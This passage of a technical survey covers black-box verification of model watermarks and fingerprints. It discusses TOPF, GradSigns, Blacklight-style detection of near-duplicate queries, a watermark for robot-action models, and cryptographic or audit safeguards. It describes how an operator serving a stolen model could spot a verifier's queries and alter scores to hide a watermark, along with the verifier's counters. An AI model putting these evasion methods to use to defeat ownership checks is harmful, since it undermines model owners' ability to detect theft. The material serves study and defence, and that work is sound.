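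The verifier asks the suspect 20 ordinary questions about subjects such as mathematics, logic and programming. They then run each answer through the owner's model and three unrelated open models, recording the log probability that each model gives to every token. For answers of up to 1,024 tokens, this produces a table with four rows and 1,024 columns. A small neural network, trained in advance on answers from the same four models, condenses the table into a list of numbers, z. The verifier averages z over the 20 answers and compares the result with the typical list c of each model:

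score = s(z, c_owner) · exp(κ·s(z, c_owner)) / Σₘ exp(κ·s(z, cₘ))

Here, s measures similarity, κ sets how sharply the formula separates the models, and the sum covers all four. The score is high only if the answers closely resemble those of the owner's model and resemble those of the other three less. The comparison with the other three matters because all good language models assign fairly high probability to sensible text.

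TOPF reached an AUC of 0.946 to 0.987 for three reasoning models, where ZeroPrint scored about 0.70, and 0.822 to 1.000 for three ordinary chat models. With a threshold that falsely flags 3% of unrelated models, it detected 54% to 100% of the descendants, depending on the original model. Its results hardly changed as the sampling became more random. In a detailed test on one reasoning model, it perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models after changes to the system prompt, paraphrasing of the questions, further training and quantization.

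TOPF failed when someone had merged the original with another model. The AUC was 0.114, so the merged model usually looked less like the original than unrelated models did. Yang and colleagues also leave deliberate evasion to future work. An operator who had a second model rewrite every answer would change the token probabilities TOPF depends on, which could be harder to withstand than a paraphrased question.

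The same paper shows how a method that relies on the suspect's own scores can fail when the API withholds most of them. LSF, an earlier fingerprint, compares a model's complete output distribution with the original model's final layer. It achieved an AUC of 0.951 with scores for the whole vocabulary, slightly better than TOPF on the same model. When the API reported only the top 20 scores, LSF did barely better than guessing.

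The table compares what these methods require. TOPMark is the only one tested with noise added to the reported scores, and none of the published tests rounded the scores.

| Method | Output needed | Queries | Bits carried | Tested changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EaaW with scores | Score for the correct class | One per bit | Up to about 3,000 | Further training, pruning, a second watermark, partly hidden inputs |
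| EaaW with labels | Label | 4,096 | 256, of which 94.5% were correct | Removal of all scores |
| TOPMark | At least three scores | One per trigger | Yes or no | Noise in the logits, further training, pruning, distillation |
| ArmSSL | Confidence scores | 40 to 400 | Yes or no | New classifier, further training, pruning |
| Mixture-of-experts watermark | Text, or all log probabilities for one token | 128 for text, 256 for log probabilities | 32 | Noise in the router, removal of experts, quantization, further training |
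| TOPF | Text | 20 | None, since it is a fingerprint | Random sampling, system prompts, paraphrased questions, further training, quantization, merging |

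## What altering scores costs the operator

An operator who rounds or perturbs every score to hide a watermark also gives worse scores to paying clients. Aramoon and colleagues argue that score perturbation is impractical because the operator cannot tell a verifier's queries from anyone else's, so ordinary clients receive the altered scores too, and because decision systems in fields such as defence, aviation and medical diagnosis need the exact scores. Their paper tests neither claim. The first is doubtful for GradSigns if the operator compares queries with one another, and the second applies only to some kinds of client.

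### Screening queries one at a time

Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, introduced the screening method that Aramoon and colleagues had in mind. The operator trains an autoencoder to reproduce a few thousand ordinary images, then passes every query through it. This tends to wash out anything unusual, such as a logo or added noise. The operator then makes two comparisons:

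- between the query and the autoencoder's version of it
- between the model's scores for those two images, because a trigger image that loses its logo often gets a different label

For each comparison, the operator sets a limit that 95% of ordinary images stay below. If a query exceeds either limit, the operator returns the scores for the autoencoder's version of the image, which usually no longer triggers the watermark.

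On CIFAR-10, this method flagged at least 98% of the trigger images for eight of the nine types that Namba and Sakuma tried, but only 27% for the ninth, a set of handwritten digits. On photographs of road signs, the rates ranged from 3% to 100%, so the method is not always reliable. Each limit also catches about 5% of ordinary images by design, so between 5% and 10% of honest queries would get an answer based on a degraded image.

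To avoid detection, Namba and Sakuma propose using unmodified training images as triggers and changing only the labels, which the operator never sees. Their own second comparison might still catch such triggers, because a model that has memorised a wrong label for one exact picture may give the right label once the autoencoder has changed the picture slightly. GradSigns avoids this problem because its images keep their correct labels.

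### Detecting near-duplicate queries

An operator can also compare each query with earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this as a defence against people who search for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Such a search usually involves long runs of very similar images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a typical detector as having a store of past queries, a measure of similarity and a threshold. If a new query is too similar to any stored one, the operator can reject it or ban the account.

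Comparing whole images with millions of others would be slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, use a short summary of each image instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, their detector works as follows:

1. Round every brightness value coarsely, in steps of 50 on the usual scale of 256 levels, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Lay out the image's 3,072 values in a single row and take every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
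3. Hash each run together with a secret random number, and keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
4. Flag the image if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of an earlier image.

With this test, the operator could flag a standard GradSigns check at the verifier's second query. Two of the check's queries differ in one input value, which belongs to at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. Changing all 20 would remove, on average, about a third of one hash from the stored 50, so usually at least 49 would still match. A larger step would not help the verifier, because even changing the value from black to white affects the same runs.

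Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five kinds of attack and four image datasets. It detected gradient-estimating attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries and flagged at least 95% of their queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. The detector needs little storage or computing time, since the summaries of a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes and searching 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds.

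These results come from searches for adversarial examples, and nobody appears to have tested such a detector on a watermark check. But the 385 versions of each image in the 64-bit CIFAR-10 check are more alike than the queries in attacks that change the whole picture, so the detector would probably catch them.

Once the operator can recognise the verifier's queries, it no longer has to alter everyone's scores. Li and colleagues recommend rejecting flagged queries, but a rejection would alert the verifier. The operator would reveal less by returning the stored scores of the earlier image. The verifier would then measure every gradient as zero, while most clients who sent two similar pictures would receive nearly the right answer. But if a person steps into one corner of a security camera's view, most of the hashes may still match, and the client would receive the answer for the empty scene.

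### What the verifier can do about detection

The verifier can make the queries less alike by moving all the carriers at once, as described earlier. This alters far more of the image than changing one value, and it needs only 65 versions of each image. A larger step weakens the match with earlier queries but increases the error from curvature. Disguising the queries in other ways is difficult. Li and colleagues added noise to attack queries, and shifted, rotated and zoomed the images. Many of the attacks then failed, and the detector caught every one that succeeded.

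Spreading the queries over time is more promising. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the store every day or two to save space. They calculate that an attacker who waited for the store to clear after each rejection would need at least 1,092 resets on average, or about three years at one a day. A GradSigns verifier would need fewer resets, because its queries do not depend on earlier answers. It could send one version of each of the 50 images per day and finish in 385 days, or in 65 days with one query per bit. But an operator could easily keep the summaries for longer. The operator might also update the model during those months, and the verifier would then be subtracting one model's loss from another's.

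Using several accounts defeats detectors that look at each account separately. It does not defeat Blacklight, which compares queries from all accounts.

The main weakness of these detectors is that honest clients also send similar images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on 100 harmless sequences of stills from fixed cameras. It flagged all 100 with the CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with the ImageNet settings. The low false-alarm rate in the original tests therefore holds only for clients whose images differ from one another. Tuning Blacklight to remove these false alarms reduced the share of attack queries it detected from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet.

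Their own detector adds a second stage that tracks how the scores change over time. Someone searching for an adversarial example chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores drift in one direction. Scores for camera stills should fluctuate without a trend. The Ljung-Box test, a standard statistical test for such trends, separates the two cases. In a trial with 100 sequences of each kind, the combined detector flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences.

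This improvement would probably make the detector worse at recognising watermark checks. A GradSigns verifier chooses all the queries in advance and can send them in any order, so the scores should show no trend and the second stage should treat them as harmless. An operator who cares more about hiding the watermark than avoiding false alarms could omit the second stage, but clients with fixed cameras would then receive altered scores most of the time.

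Some watermarks can be verified without near-duplicate queries. A CosWM verifier extracts the wave from ordinary images, and a TOPMark verifier sends each rotated image once. The claim that an operator can't recognise the verifier's queries is therefore stronger for these two methods than for GradSigns, which it was meant to defend.

### Which clients need exact scores

The second claim concerns clients who use the scores themselves, and some certainly do. Hu and colleagues cite medical decision systems, driving software and recommendation engines as examples of services that report several scores. But most language-model services report no scores, so the argument hardly applies to an operator who serves a stolen language model.

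Even when a service reports scores, the harm from altering them depends on what the client does with them. The table shows the car example under the GradSigns perturbation, which moves a random amount from the top score to the lowest. The amount moved is at most about 0.0056 in the middle column and about 0.485 in the last.

| What the client uses | Top three kept in order | Only the top label kept |
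|---|---|---|
| The label | No effect | No effect |
| A list of the five likeliest classes | The least likely class appears on it in 73% of answers | The same error in more than 99% of answers |
| A rule that accepts scores of at least 0.95 | No effect on this image | The image fails in 96% of answers |
| A calibrated probability | Squared error rises by 0.00001 | Squared error rises by 0.08 |

Neither shift affects a client who needs only the label, such as someone sorting photographs into folders. A client who needs a ranking is also unaffected if the ranking stops at third place. Below that, even the smaller shift can make the ranking wrong by lifting class 10 above several other classes. The true scores are 0.0004 for class 10 and 0.0019 for class 5, so any shift above 0.0015 puts class 10 among the top five.

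When a client applies a threshold to the scores, the harm depends on how many scores lie close to it. Suppose a client processes 10,000 images a day, accepts those with a score of at least 0.95 and has a person check the rest. If 200 of the images have true scores spread evenly between 0.95 and 0.96, shifts of up to 0.0056 would push about 56 of them below the threshold. The client would pay for these unnecessary checks each day but would not wrongly accept any image, because the operator only lowers the top score.

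### The cost for a calibrated probability

A probability is calibrated if events given a probability of 97% happen 97% of the time. Suppose an event has the true probability p and the operator reports p − φ. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error of the report is

E[(Y − p + φ)²] = p(1 − p) + φ²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with perfect scores, and the second is the harm from the alteration. The product of the two errors averages to zero because Y equals p on average. If φ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a, the average of φ² is a²/3, which is 0.00001 for a = 0.0056 and 0.078 for a = 0.485.

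For the car image, p(1 − p) is 0.029. The smaller shift adds 0.04% to that, which no client could detect in practice. The larger shift makes the total error almost four times as large, and the scores become nearly useless as probabilities. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, rounding to one decimal adds about 0.0008, which is roughly 80 times as much as the GradSigns perturbation adds and a hundredth of what the larger shift adds.

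A small shift adds little squared error, but it can be very large compared with a small probability, and this is a serious problem. Suppose the ten classes are diagnoses, class 10 is a dangerous disease, and a hospital orders another test whenever the probability of that disease reaches 0.5%. The true probability is 0.04%, so this patient does not need the test. Even if the operator keeps the top three classes in order, the shift would raise the reported probability above 0.5% in 18% of answers.

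A lender has a similar problem, since banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default by the amount they would lose. If class 10 stood for a default that costs $10,000, the true expected loss would be $4, but the estimate from the altered scores would average $32.

The argument that critical systems need exact scores is partly right. Few systems need every digit, and even honest services return scores with some numerical noise. But an alteration that keeps the top three classes in order and barely changes the top score can still harm a client who acts on small probabilities.

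The operator can reduce the total error further by applying the larger shift only to flagged queries. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries, the average increase in squared error across all honest queries falls from 0.08 to 0.00008. The increase can be much larger for individual clients, because the false alarms fall mainly on those who send similar images. One of them might receive altered scores all day.

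### A test on robots

In robot control, researchers can measure the operator's loss more directly by altering a model's commands and counting how often the robot still completes its task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

These models start from random noise and turn it into a short series of motor commands, called a chunk. The owner marks up to five chunks in each run by mixing in secret noise:

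z′ = √(1 − β²)·z + β·r

Here z is the ordinary noise, r is noise generated from the owner's key, and β sets the strength of the mark. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the mixture has the same distribution as ordinary noise and nobody without the key can tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues used β = 1, which replaces all the ordinary noise in the marked chunks.

Unlike the other watermarks in these sections, this one is in the software that supplies the noise, not in the model's parameters. It works only while the operator runs the owner's sealed package. A copy trained on the robot's movements did not inherit the watermark, and detection was no better than guessing.

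To check a robot, the verifier records its commands and searches for the noise that would make the owner's model produce them. The verifier then measures how closely that noise matches the key, and repeats the measurement with 32 false keys to see how close a match occurs by chance. The results of several runs are added together. Liu and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, each on a set of one-arm tasks and a set of two-arm tasks. With 16 runs and a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked models, they detected the watermark every time in all four combinations, but the actual false-positive rate for LingBot-VA on two-arm tasks was 2.4%.

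They then acted as an operator who alters the commands on their way to the motors by limiting their size (clipping), averaging them over time (smoothing), adding random errors (jitter) or delaying them. For LingBot-VA, none of these changes affected detection with 16 runs. For π0.5 on two-arm tasks, only delays lowered the detection rate, to about 84%, and 64 runs brought it back to 100%. Detection was harder for π0.5 on one-arm tasks, partly because the verifier sees only 7 of the model's 32 output values.

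| Change to π0.5's commands, one-arm tasks | Detected with 16 runs | Detected with 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping, most harmful setting | 39% | 97% |
| Smoothing, standard | 69% | 100% |
| Smoothing, strongest | 2% | 9% |
| Jitter, standard | 85% | 100% |
| Jitter, strongest | 5% | 17% |

Most changes therefore failed to hide the watermark from a verifier willing to collect more runs. The strongest smoothing and jitter did hide it, and the robot still completed about 95% of its tasks, nearly the same as without interference. In the paper's formula, the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the watermark despite these changes would take several hundred runs.

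Liu and colleagues argue that an operator generally can't hide the mark without damaging the robot's performance. Their example is clipping on the two-arm tasks with π0.5. Clipping made the robot perform worse there, but it did not hide the mark, as the detection rate stayed at 100% with 16 runs. The two changes that hid the mark best barely lowered the success rate, which is the paper's measure of performance, but that measure does not capture rougher movement or extra wear on the motors.

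Liu and colleagues also tested an older kind of watermark, which adds a faint, regular wave directly to the commands, at one to two cycles per second. A filter that removes only that narrow band cut single-run detection from 82% to 17% for π0.5 and from 95% to 18% for LingBot-VA. It changed the commands far less than the alterations that reduced task success. An operator can remove a watermark without making the output much less useful if the watermark occupies a part of the output that clients do not use. GradSigns has the same weakness, since hardly any client needs the fifth decimal place of a score.

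### Comparing answers with those of other clients

An operator who alters only suspicious queries gives different answers to the same question, and a verifier can look for the difference with the help of an ordinary client. The order of the queries matters:

1. The client sends an image with one pixel changed, before anyone has sent a similar image, and records the scores.
2. The verifier later sends the original image and many changed versions, including the one that the client sent.
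3. The two compare their scores for the version they both sent.

If the operator adds random shifts to flagged queries or returns stored scores from the original image, the two sets of scores should differ. If the API reports too few decimals to show the effect of a one-pixel change, the verifier can use an image with a larger change that still looks like a near-duplicate. An operator who alters a tenth of the flagged answers would go undetected in a single comparison 90% of the time, but 44 comparisons would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one altered answer.

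A verifier can check whether the operator is altering its scores by comparing them with the scores another client receives for the same inputs. This takes only a few dozen queries and doesn't need the operator's cooperation. However, the operator must not suspect the other client, and the verifier must first measure how much scores vary for innocent reasons. A model update between the two queries would also produce a difference. If the operator alters everyone's scores in the same way, the comparison won't detect it, but all of the operator's clients will then receive altered scores.

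### Proofs, trusted hardware and inspection

Other safeguards need the operator's cooperation, which a licence or a court might require. In the most rigorous one, the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters and attaches a proof to every answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced this output from this input, without revealing the parameters. If everyone checks against the same commitment, the operator cannot change a score after the model has computed it or use different models for clients and verifiers.

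Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which makes it more practical for a small image classifier than for a large language model. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the operator has to convert the model's arithmetic, which may change the scores slightly. The proof covers whatever calculation the operator has committed to, so if that calculation rounds the scores at the end, the proof will correctly confirm the rounded scores. The commitment therefore has to specify which calculation the operator is allowed to run, including how it handles the final scores.

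Trusted hardware offers a similar assurance for much less computation. The model runs in a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs a statement that identifies the program and the parameters. The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protection against physical tampering. The signature must also cover each answer, or the operator could run the approved program on one machine and send clients the output of another. As with a proof, someone has to check that the approved program doesn't alter the scores.

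An audit is an alternative that takes less computation. The operator keeps a log of queries and answers that cannot be changed later, and an auditor with access to the model recalculates some of the answers. Recalculating a random 1% adds roughly 1% to the computation. However, random samples often miss rare alterations. If the operator alters one answer in a thousand, the auditor has to recalculate about 4,600 answers for a 99% chance of finding an altered one. Recalculating the answers to the verifier's own queries works better, since those are the answers the operator has a reason to alter. The auditor has to allow for small numerical differences between machines, as *DiFR* does for language models.

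An expert with direct access to the model's parameters does not need the reported scores. The expert can compute the exact gradients for all of an image's carriers in a single backward pass, the same calculation used in training. Verifying a 64-bit CIFAR-10 watermark then takes 50 backward passes instead of 19,250 queries, and rounding or noise in the API cannot affect the result.

An operator could submit an unrelated model of similar quality instead of the one that serves clients. To detect this, the expert should run the submitted model on inputs that ordinary clients have already sent and compare its scores with the ones those clients received. A different model would produce different scores for many of these inputs, particularly images that are hard to classify.
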